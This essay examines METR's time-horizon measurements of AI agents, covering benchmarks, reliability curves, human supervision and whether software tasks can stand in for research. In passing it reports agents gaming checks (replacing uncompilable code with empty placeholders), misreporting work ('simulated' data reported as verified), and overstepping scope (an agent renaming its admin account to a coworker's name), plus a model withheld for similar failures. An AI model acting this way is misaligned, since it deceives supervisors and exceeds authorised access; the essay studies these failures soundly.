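METR is trying to find out with TH2, which has longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR found that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. In the title of their report, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as both "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

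The lengths of the longest tasks are only estimates, because timing people on them would be slow and expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000 at its minimum rate of $50 an hour. Experienced programmers might also have to leave their jobs to take part. Each task would need more than one attempt. If half of the attempts failed after using the full 160 hours, getting two successful times would take four attempts and cost $32,000 per task, or $640,000 for 20 tasks.

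Some conclusions depend more than others on estimated task lengths. If a model completes half of a group of tasks that METR lists at 40 hours, an expert can examine what the completed tasks involved, even if the estimate is wrong. But the claim that the model has a 40-hour horizon depends on the estimate. If the tasks would really take a skilled person 20 hours, the horizon is also 20 hours.

With TH2, METR can observe models attempting very long tasks instead of extrapolating beyond the longest tasks in TH1.1.

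The change of tasks also complicates comparisons over time. METR wrote that the TH1.1 update had shown how important it is to define the range of tasks on which a suite should measure performance. TH2 widens that range much further. A model's horizon on TH2 and an older model's horizon on TH1.1 do not measure quite the same thing, so a doubling time calculated across both suites partly reflects the change of tasks.

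### Horizons on a different benchmark

WeirdML offers a partial check because it uses different tasks and a different way of estimating human time. It consists of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. In one, the model receives 1,000 clouds of 512 points, with a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star hidden among random noise in each cloud. The model must write a program that learns to recognise the shapes. The program runs for at most two minutes on a single graphics processor.

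*WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) uses language models' estimates of human working time because the benchmark's creator could not afford to time people. Four models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need, without AI help, to reach each of five scores from 25% to 95%. Their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The rest of the method resembles METR's.

The resulting horizons are much longer than METR's:

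| Model | METR, TH1.1 | WeirdML | WeirdML as a multiple of METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023 versions) | About 3.5 min | 24 min | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 14.5 h | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 37.7 h | 3 |

WeirdML results put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at close to 40 hours in February 2026, but there is good reason to doubt that figure. It relies on language models' estimates of how long the tasks would take humans. The benchmark's creator estimated the times for three of the tasks before looking at the models' estimates, and the creator's figures were three to eight times lower. Adjusting all the estimates to match brings the horizons close to METR's, though the post calls this "probably a coincidence". The two benchmarks also use different human baselines. METR allowed its contractors to use language models on its longest machine-learning tasks, which would have shortened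 their times and therefore the AI models' horizons.

The two series agree much better on the growth rate. WeirdML horizons doubled every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8. The post compares this with METR's doubling times of seven months since 2019 and roughly four months since early 2024. METR's TH1.1 estimate for models since 2023 covers a period closer to WeirdML's. Its doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, is well within WeirdML's interval. With the adjusted human times, WeirdML's doubling time is 5.7 months, and the intervals still overlap.

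The WeirdML and METR estimates agree less about what happened after 2024. On WeirdML, the time horizon rose from 1.1 hours for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every four and a half months. METR's January estimate of the doubling time for models since 2024 was just under three months. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds no change in its trend around 2024, but it includes only a couple of earlier models, so a change would be hard to detect.

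Similarly, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a newer version of WeirdML. These fields suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, because companies can check the answers automatically. WeirdML gives models no external tools, and recent training has not focused on working without them. Epoch AI warns that its WeirdML data cover only about a year before the first models trained to reason at length, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

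The WeirdML results also show a problem with using human time to measure difficulty. GPT-5 had a shorter horizon when success meant scoring at least 90% than when it meant scoring 25 or 50%. Finding one clever idea that lifts the score to 95% might take a person as long as writing a lot of routine code that gets it to 50%, but the AI would presumably have a much bigger advantage on the routine code.

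### Could companies raise their scores by training on similar tasks?

*How to game the METR plot*, by Shashwat Goel, argues that horizons could grow faster than the general ability to do long tasks if companies train their models on the kinds of task METR uses. Goel is concerned that METR's chart measures exactly what companies are working on. He does not accuse any company of targeting the chart, since companies have other reasons to train on the same material.

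Goel found from the public descriptions of METR's main collection of tasks that most of those lasting roughly one and a half to three and a half hours were either machine-learning engineering or "capture the flag" contests, in which the player breaks into a computer system to find hidden text. OpenAI had said publicly that it was working on these skills for its Codex coding models. A competitor could collect or buy practice problems of both kinds.

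Goel's best example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may have had too little of this practice. It completed around 60% of METR's one-to-two-hour tasks but none of those lasting two to four hours. The longer group had only six tasks, most of them capture-the-flag contests, and Goel suspects that Anthropic had held back on cybersecurity training for safety reasons. The failures pulled the fitted curve down, giving the model a horizon of 59 minutes. Goel offers no direct evidence about Anthropic's training, but the example shows how much one topic can affect the result.

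Small gains in the underlying score also produce large gains in the horizon. A commenter on the post noted that o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had average scores of 66%, 70% and 75% on METR's original tasks. Their horizons were 94, 138 and 289 minutes. The five-point gain from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 doubled the horizon, which equals about four to six months of progress at the rates METR measured on TH1. If each task counted equally, five points would be eight or nine tasks out of 170.

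Goel goes further and suggests that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's choice of curve. He recovered a similar trend using only each model's average score and a fixed slope. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that other curves also give an exponential trend. The employee attributed this to METR's tasks being spread fairly evenly across each doubling of length and to models' average scores rising at a steady rate. Another commenter estimated success rates near each task length without assuming an overall curve, and got a similar trend with wider intervals. Goel then said he was starting to think the curve did not matter much, and that the choice of topics was the bigger risk.

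The evidence on that risk is mixed. When METR re-scored models without its public tasks, only Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell substantially, and METR found no sign of memorised answers. Epoch AI found that progress sped up mainly in fields that companies target, which is consistent with Goel's argument.

TH1.1 was a weak test of whether earlier gains came mainly from practising METR's old tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better on it than on TH1, but all 73 tasks METR added came from the collection whose descriptions Goel had read. TH2 is a harder test because its new tasks are longer and more varied. If practice on the old tasks explained most of the earlier gains, progress should have stalled on TH2, but METR reports continued exponential improvement on some capabilities. Companies may still have trained heavily on automatically checkable work in general. The resulting gains on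 such work would be real, and METR's horizons should include them, but they might not carry over to tasks that can't be checked automatically.

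## How reliability and supervision change the result

A model left alone with a task at its 50% horizon is as likely to fail as to succeed, and the user has to check the work to find out which happened. When METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm in May 2026, Marcus objected that a chart based on only 50% success does not address reliability at all. He considers reliability the key problem with generative AI, and pointed out that there are no data at 95% or 99% success.

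A reader commenting on Marcus's article gave the usual reply that a 50% success rate would be a disaster if the output went straight to a customer, but is very useful if a person reviews it first. The person can run the agent, keep the successes and throw away the rest. Since the agent is cheap, a failed attempt wastes little more than the time needed to notice the failure.

An agent that often fails saves time only if its failures are quick to detect. Suppose a job would take an engineer 40 hours, and the cost of running the agent is negligible. She lets the agent try once, checks the result, and does the job herself if the agent failed. If the agent succeeds half the time, she spends an average of 20 hours on the job, plus the time spent checking. Her total is 22 hours if checking takes two hours, but 45 if it takes 25, which is more than the 40 hours she would have spent without the agent.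 In general, delegating saves her time only if the checking time, as a fraction of the time the job would take her, is less than the agent's success rate.

She may also miss some failures. If she misses one in five, one in six of the jobs she accepts is wrong. Good tests can make software quick to check, but checking a research result may mean repeating the experiment, which can take nearly as long as the original work. Running the agent ten times then adds to her work, because she has ten results to check.

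Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to fail together, as METR's runs of GPT-5 showed. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and has even odds on the rest. A second attempt raises its success rate from 50% to 58%, whereas it would rise to 75% if the attempts were independent.

### Ord's constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success falls as tasks get longer. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, however far it has already got. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the agent has a half-life, which is equal to its 50% horizon. Each further half-life of task length halves the chance of success:

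p = (1/2)^(t/T)

Here t is the task's human time and T is the half-life.

The model fits a task with many steps, where the agent must get every step right and its chance of failing one does not depend on the others. It also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily complete a two-day task. Ord notes that an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

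The horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For an agent with a half-life of 16 hours, these horizons are about five hours, two and a half hours and 14 minutes. Ord calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be a little under two years.

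A 40-hour task is two and a half half-lives long for this agent, so it succeeds 18% of the time. Now suppose a human splits the task into five eight-hour parts, checks each one, and has the agent retry it once if it is wrong:

- One attempt at a part succeeds with probability (1/2)^(8/16), or 71%.
- At least one of two attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.29², or 91%.
- All five parts succeed with probability 0.914^5, or 64%.

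Retrying the whole 40-hour task once would raise the success rate only to 32%, because the second attempt would also have to get every part right. Allowing up to four attempts at each part would raise it to 96%.

The 64% depends on several generous assumptions. The work has to divide into parts that a human can check separately, and the human has to catch every error without rejecting good work. A failed attempt must do no lasting damage, and the retry's chance of success must not depend on the first attempt having failed. If the agent always succeeded at some parts and always failed at others, the success rate would stay at 18% even with retries.

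Splitting the task makes no difference by itself, since an agent working unchecked also completes all five parts in a row 18% of the time. The whole gain comes from the human, who has to make at least five checks for the task to be finished. Under the strict reading of Amodei's test, each retry the human orders is an intervention, and the agent still has only an 18% chance of finishing without one.

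### Which curve fits the data better

Ord's curve assumes a constant failure rate and has one adjustable number, compared with two in METR's logistic curve. Ord drew his curve over METR's 2025 results and judged that it fitted about as well, though he did not test this formally. The curve did not fit human performance. With a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, people would have completed under 1% of 12-hour tasks if their failure rate were constant, but they completed more than 20%.

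Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as the task goes on:

p = (1/2)^((t/T)^k)

When k is 1, this model is the same as Ord's. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his assumption of a constant failure rate was probably wrong.

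METR's curve fits only slightly better than the Weibull. Each curve was the better fit for seven of the 14 AI models Hamilton compared, and a combined analysis marginally favoured METR's. The table shows what the three curves imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The percentages are calculated using Ord's typical k of 0.6 and an illustrative slope of 0.8 for METR's curve.

| Human time | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, slope 0.8 |
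|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 88% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 30% | 32% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 14% |

Assuming a constant rate therefore underestimates success on 40-hour tasks and overestimates it on one-hour tasks. Checkpoints also help less under the two better-fitting curves. If each part is as hard as a separate eight-hour task, a task split into five checked parts with one retry each succeeds 49% of the time under either curve, compared with about 30% for the unchecked task.

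At very high reliability, the curves differ much more. Ord notes that the Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that we can't tell from the data which is right.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves mathematically that a curve fitted across many tasks can't show that the risk of failure falls during any one of them. Such a curve therefore can't justify supervising an agent closely for the first few hours and then relaxing. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 64 hours on easy tasks and four hours on hard ones, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of both at every length. The agent completes half of the 12-hour tasks. A single half-life of 12 hours would predict 10% success on 40-hour tasks, but the agent completes 32% of them, nearly all easy ones. Its failure rate appears to fall over time, even though it is constant during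 each task.

Zhao solves this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the risk of failure is constant, succeeding twice at a task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a similar task that is twice as long. If the risk falls as the agent works, the single long run is more likely to succeed, because the agent goes through the risky early stage only once. If the risk rises, the long run is less likely to succeed.

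In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which the evidence clearly favoured a falling risk of failure. For the five strongest models in the older TH1 data, it favoured a rising risk. Results were mixed in the newer TH1.1 data, and the effect was not clear for any of the ten strongest models when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which can't be confirmed from these data. For now, a supervisor has no good reason to stop checking a run because it has started well.

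### What a supervisor does during a long run

A supervisor answers the agent's questions, catches errors before later steps build on them, and checks the final result. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day run that needed a person to look in once a day. The agent had to reproduce a published result about training models on out-of-date data. It ran about 40 experiments, and its working memory was cleared 47 times, so it wrote its plans, results and the person's past decisions to files and reread them each time it started.

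The agent reproduced the result and referred 25 matters to the person, or two or three a day. The project record lists nine decisions that only the person could make. The count of referrals does not separate clarifying questions from requests for help, so it doesn't show whether the run would pass the strict reading.

Other AI sessions did some of the supervising. A reviewer with no memory of the earlier conversation examined plans and evidence 30 times and made seven critical findings. In one case, it found that a model could satisfy the automatic check on a new set of tasks without solving them, so the agent rebuilt the set. Nijkamp and colleagues describe their run as an existence proof. They did not do a comparison run without the reviewer, and the agent was reproducing an already published result.

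Catching errors early matters because agents often build on them for a long time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origin of the error in 95 failed multi-agent runs. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. If progress through the run matches progress in human time, an error with these timings in a 40-hour task would occur on the first eight-hour day and go unnoticed until the fifth.

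The first error can come early even if the failure rate stays constant over time. With Ord's constant rate and a half-life of 16 hours, half of the failed attempts at a 40-hour task would go wrong before they were 31% of the way through.

The agents usually had enough information to notice the problem. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms concerned as verified.

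Wang and colleagues also found that no response fully removed an error, even though agents or tools had flagged a problem in 29 runs. This result makes agents look worse at correcting errors than they are, because the study included only failures, and a run in which an agent removed the error would often have succeeded. In the failed runs, the agent typically changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, and so ran into the same problem again.

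In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so going back to an earlier point would have repeated it. This is a problem for the checkpoint calculation. A supervisor would have had to find the mistake and explain it to the agent, which takes more skill and time than ordering a retry.

The study provides less evidence about runs that last for days. The typical run had 33 steps in one of the study's main groups and nine in the other, and most tasks were questions to answer in a closed test environment. Anthropic's Claude annotated the runs. In 59% of the runs that had a human label for where the error began, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that label.

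### The Bun port

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

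Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, which wrote them up as a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then ran about 50 workflows. In each one, some agents wrote or repaired code while others looked for mistakes. At the peak, 64 agents were working at once.

About two minutes into the full translation, the agents began interfering with one another's work through the shared version-control system, and Sumner had the workflow changed to forbid the commands responsible. When he later asked for code that would compile, the agents replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The computer also ran out of disk space and crashed several times. For most of the 11 days, he read the output and changed the instructions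 when something went wrong.

The work was unusually easy to check. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that did not depend on Zig, so the same tests worked on the new version. Sumner merged the translation once every test passed on all platforms. Even so, 19 known errors got through, all of which the team has since fixed. One came from necessary code placed inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of the released program, so the code never ran there.

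The new version was good enough that Anthropic began shipping it in its Claude Code product in June, according to Sumner, and Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his own installation.

If Sumner's estimate is right, one engineer's 11 days replaced about 70 times as much human work, not counting the later security reviews and repairs. The agents' work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The result does not show that an agent can do a year's work by itself. Sumner does not say how many times he intervened, and some of his interventions changed how every agent worked. METR would also not count the whole port as one long task, because agents could translate many files separately and in parallel. The later stages, in which the translated files had to work together, were closer to a single long task.

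### Staying within the task

An agent can finish a job and still fail the person who assigned it if it takes unauthorised actions along the way. Avoiding such actions matters in supervised work too, but it matters more when nobody is watching.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer. The delay was an ordinary failure, but renaming the account was a different kind of problem because changing user accounts was not part of the task and the agent never changed the name back.

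In September 2026, OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for release in October, partly because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model also fell short in how it told users what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports one improvement, that the model was less likely to stop before a task was complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

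An agent with a longer time horizon isn't necessarily safer to leave unsupervised, because the persistence that helps it finish a hard task may also lead it to exceed the limits set for it. METR accounts for some of these violations by counting the use of forbidden methods as failure. A score based only on the finished product would not reflect them.

Misreporting and breaches of scope also weaken the argument for running a cheap agent repeatedly and keeping the successes. When an agent misreports its work, every check takes longer because the supervisor has to reconstruct what happened. When it acts outside its scope, the supervisor may be unable to undo the damage, since discarding bad code doesn't recall a message the agent sent or restore a record it deleted.

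## Whether software tasks can stand in for research projects

METR measures time horizons mainly on software tasks, so anyone applying Amodei's test to research has to decide what those horizons imply about research projects. For software tasks to be a valid stand-in, a model's success on long ones should predict its success on research of the same length, and should continue to do so as models improve.

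The two success rates don't have to be equal for software tasks to stand in for research projects. Suppose the research horizon is always a tenth of the software horizon. A model with a 40-hour software horizon then has a 4-hour research horizon. The research horizon reaches 40 hours 3.3 doublings later, or after about a year at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

A changing ratio is much harder to allow for. If software horizons doubled every 3.6 months and research horizons every 7.2, software horizons would grow about 100-fold in two years and research horizons only tenfold. Someone who assumed a fixed ratio would then overestimate the research horizon by a factor of ten, and could not detect the mistake from further software results.

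### The case for software tasks

Much of AI research is engineering. The researcher whose model had become worse at following short instructions might spend most of her week writing code to train variants of the model, restarting jobs that crashed, running tests and plotting the results. An agent that can't do these things can't do her project, however good its ideas are. When METR (2026) announced TH1.1, it described its task collections as designed to capture "skills required for research or software engineering".

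Some research can be scored automatically, and there is little difference between a research project of this kind and a software task. In the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition, entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. They don't know the best method in advance, but they can test any method by timing a run. Muon, a training method that AI companies have since adopted for much larger models, came out of this competition. METR (2026) used a constrained version of the speedrun when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release.

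Long software tasks and long research tasks also seem to require the same general abilities. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. An agent has to plan, keep track of what it has tried and recover from mistakes, whether it is running a month of experiments or migrating a company's billing software. If these are the abilities agents lack, improving them through training on software tasks should also help with research.

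Horizons have also grown exponentially outside software. In July 2025, METR published a study that applied its method to existing benchmarks, including science questions, competition mathematics, programming contests, computer use and self-driving. METR estimated human completion times where nobody had measured them. In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months.

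Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly, but they were growing at a similar rate. At one doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind software. Supporters of the proxy need this pattern, because even a large gap between two fields can be corrected for if it stays roughly constant.

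The study supports them only in part. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months, so growth rates differ between fields. The science and mathematics benchmarks also consist of questions with known answers. Rapid progress on them is good evidence that exponential growth isn't limited to programming, but weaker evidence about work whose answers aren't known in advance.

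### The case against

Agents working on software rely heavily on checks. An agent translating a program can run the tests, read the errors and try again, hundreds of times a day if the tests are quick. A researcher whose experiments each take a day gets five results in a working week, unless she can run several at once. An agent that finishes a 40-hour software task by making hundreds of small corrections may fail at a 40-hour research project with slow experiments, because it can run only a few and has to choose each one well.

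An experiment can also mislead. If an agent tests 20 ideas that don't work, and random variation makes each one look successful 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like a discovery. If the agent repeats every promising experiment once and accepts only ideas that succeed twice, the chance falls to about 5%. An agent with good engineering skills can easily run the repeats, but it still has to suspect the first result, and repetition doesn't help if the experiment's design is flawed.

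Research also includes choosing the question. Before an agent sees a task, someone at METR has written it and decided that the problem is worth solving and can be solved. Research projects commonly have the difficulties that Lee notes in real workplaces: it is sometimes unclear what task needs doing, goals may change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

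For the same reason, a six-month project is more than a series of one-day tasks. Over six months, or about 130 working days, an agent with a 99% chance of getting each day's work right would get every day right 27% of the time. Even this calculation assumes that someone has listed the 130 tasks in advance. Nobody can do that in research, because each day's result determines whether the next day's task is still worth doing. Marcus makes a related complaint about software itself, where an engineer's real job may be to oversee projects lasting months or years.

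Critics of the proxy also have a reason to expect the gap to widen. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics, where a program can check each answer. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If companies can train models on millions of checkable problems but on far fewer research tasks that require judgement to grade, time horizons on software tasks could grow steadily faster than those on research. Supporters of the proxy expect the general abilities learned from checkable problems to carry over. The two sides disagree about how much of research judgement is the ability to stay on course through a long task, and how much is a separate skill that programming practice doesn't teach.

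### How METR's tasks differ from real work

Kwa and colleagues named five systematic differences between METR's tasks and real ones. Research projects are on the difficult side of all five:

| METR's tasks | An example from research |
|---|---|
| A program can score every task | Experts have to decide whether a result holds and whether it matters |
| The agent does not interact with other autonomous agents | Colleagues compete for the same computers, and a rival group may publish first |
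| Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource | The budget allows only two large training runs |
| Very few tasks punish a single mistake | A fault in the data ruins a training run that took a month |
| The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it | Another laboratory releases a better model halfway through the project |

To measure how much such differences matter, they then defined 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a mistake is irreversible, whether the agent lacks a way to check its own work, and whether it has to look for information the instructions leave out. They gave every task that takes a person at least a minute one point for each factor that applied.

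The tasks' average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so every task in the suite was less messy than the research the suite is supposed to stand in for.

After controlling for task length, each extra point of messiness lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points. A task that scored 9 would be nearly six points messier than average. If the effect were linear, a model that completed 80% of tasks of average messiness would complete only about a third of equally long tasks that scored 9. This is a rough illustration, since the data contain no tasks that messy, and the same line would give a negative success rate for a task that scored 15.

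Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier half of the tasks than on the cleaner half, but improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau. This is the most direct evidence that the gap between clean and messy work stays constant as models improve, which supports using software tasks as a proxy for research projects. However, it covers only models released up to early 2025, and a program scored even the messier tasks.

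Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), draws a harsher conclusion from the same data. He points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and thinks METR should have made this its main result because those tasks are more realistic. His criticism of the level of performance has merit, because METR's well-known chart shows the length of task that models could do under favourable conditions, and many readers took it to describe work in general.

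The 30% figure is a poor guide to current models because the best 50% horizon grew about twelvefold over the following year. A chart of the messier half would also not have changed the estimated speed of progress much. Even the half of the tasks that Witkin calls the most realistic is still far from research. He does not address this limitation, which is the most important one for testing whether software tasks can stand in for research projects.

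### Code that passes tests and code fit to merge

A task that can be scored automatically may still involve judgement about quality. In August 2025, METR compared automatic scoring with human review on real programming work. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken experienced developers 1.3 hours on average. METR first scored the agent's code with the projects' own tests. People then reviewed the code as a maintainer would when deciding whether to merge it into the project.

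The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of it could be merged as it stood. Even the code that worked included too few tests, lacked documentation or did not follow the project's conventions. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a version that had passed the tests, a third of the time a developer took to do the whole task.

The success rate of zero came from only 18 tasks, so the true share of mergeable code could have been more than 10%. The result also no longer describes what agents can do, because the agent tested was far weaker than those of 2026. In the Bun port, for example, Sumner merged the agents' translation once it passed the tests, although he had corrected the process along the way.

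The explanation for the gap has held up better than the number itself. Agents meet the requirements that a test checks and often neglect the rest. In software, the neglected parts are usually easy to see. A maintainer can notice missing documentation in minutes, and a company can add an automatic check for a convention. Similar faults in research, such as a comparison with too weak a baseline or an explanation that fits the data but is wrong, are harder to spot, and a reviewer may need to repeat the work to find them.

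The 26 minutes also show why the gap matters differently for speed and for autonomy. The agent saved the developer up to two thirds of the work on those tasks, but it didn't finish any of them by an employer's standard.

### Tasks without an automatic score

METR tested judgement more directly in November 2026. Alongside the longer tasks in TH2, Kinniment and colleagues gave models open-ended work relevant to automating AI research. In one task, the model had to design a new evaluation for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the design. In another, it had to score philosophical arguments.

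Designing an evaluation is a sensible test because it is a small piece of METR's own research. The designer has to choose an ability worth measuring, devise a task that measures it, and foresee how a model could score well without having the ability. No program can check whether the resulting evaluation is good, and the people who graded it were also the people who would use it.

Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This seems at first to contradict its report that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

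The two statements are compatible if a design only has to be competent to meet the bar, but staff would call it useful only if they wanted to run it. A manager might narrowly pass a job applicant's proposal and still have no use for it. This is an interpretation, because Newsroom America does not define the bar. METR is not reported to have called the designs "borderline useful", a phrase that would merge the two judgements. The models also improved clearly over a year, so it would be wrong to call them hopeless at the task.

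Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though Newsroom America does not give the margin. This skill matters for AI research because researchers often have to judge an argument before any experiment can settle it. For instance, they may have to decide whether a safety method that works on today's models would still work on a model that was trying to defeat it. In September, METR had already tested Opus 5.5 on a similar ability using Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments.

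This kind of test has an unusual weakness because its standard of correctness is a set of opinions. If human raters disagree about an argument, a model that disagrees with their average may be wrong, or it may have noticed something they missed. Comparing models with people is most informative while the models are clearly worse. Once models match human raters, it will be hard to tell whether they have become better.

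Both results count against treating a software horizon as a research horizon. By November 2026 the best models had horizons of many hours on software, yet they had only just reached METR's bar for a design task and still trailed people at weighing arguments. Lower performance alone would not invalidate the proxy, because forecasters could correct for a constant gap. But they also need the rate of improvement, which the ratings don't provide. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is progress, but the labels have no units, so nobody can calculate a doubling time to compare with the 3.6 months for software. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the work, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

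Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's move to more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and he thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

### Objections to the measurements themselves

Some critics doubt that METR's horizons are meaningful even for software. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis raise the most basic objection in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). They praise METR's tasks as diverse, challenging and carefully made, but object to using the time experts take to complete them as a scale of difficulty for AI. One task, which involves matching payments across time zones and currencies, has a 3,000-word specification and took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

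They argue that the time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length. Someone could build one reasonable set of counting and question-answering tasks on which GPT-4 scores 50% at 30 seconds of human time, and another on which it does so at 20 minutes. They therefore call METR's four-minute figure for GPT-4 completely arbitrary.

Their example shows that a horizon is specific to a set of tasks. METR's own results support this, since the choice of tasks changed GPT-5's horizon by more than half. But "completely arbitrary" goes too far, because researchers can check whether human time predicts success on a given set of tasks, and on METR's it does. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AIs rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes. Researchers can also use a fixed set of tasks to track improvement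 from one model to the next, even if another set would have given different horizons.

The time a task takes humans does not predict a model's success on every software benchmark. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, although the price should roughly reflect the hours of work. Anyone who wants to use human time as a scale for research would need to show that it predicts success on research projects too.

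Marcus and Davis's best example is songwriting. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade. They ask whether METR would average the two. METR's method would take the geometric mean. If Dylan took four hours and Cohen had worked full time for five years, or about 10,000 hours, writing a song would count as a 200-hour task, which is far from the time either man spent.

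Variation in how long people take is a stronger objection to a research horizon than to a software horizon. Skilled programmers given the same specification work at different speeds, but they are building the same thing. One researcher may find the explanation for a strange result within an hour, while another may look for it for months. The length of a research project depends partly on luck and is often unknown until somebody has finished it. A "40-hour research project" is therefore a much vaguer unit than a 40-hour programming task.

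Marcus and Davis also criticised METR's publicity for leaving out the technical paper's careful caveats, and social media users for applying a result about software to all cognitive work. METR's cross-domain study, published soon afterwards, only partly supports applying the result more widely. Horizons grew exponentially in most of the fields METR examined, but their lengths differed greatly between fields, and METR did not examine open-ended research.

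Witkin's other objections are about the tasks and the people METR timed. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, METR's main collection, have public solutions that models may have seen in training. He matched 35 of the 46 task families in METR's 2025 analysis to the public descriptions and found that 11 had public solutions and ten more had public tasks. He concludes that nearly two thirds of the HCAST tasks METR used carry some risk of contamination.

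METR's later check, which left out the public tasks, suggests that this risk had little effect on most models' horizons. Only Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell substantially.

Witkin is more troubled by the measurements of how long humans took to complete the tasks. METR recruited its contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks and, by his estimate, used only about three successful attempts per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so those who worked more slowly earned more. Longer human times make an AI's achievements look more impressive.

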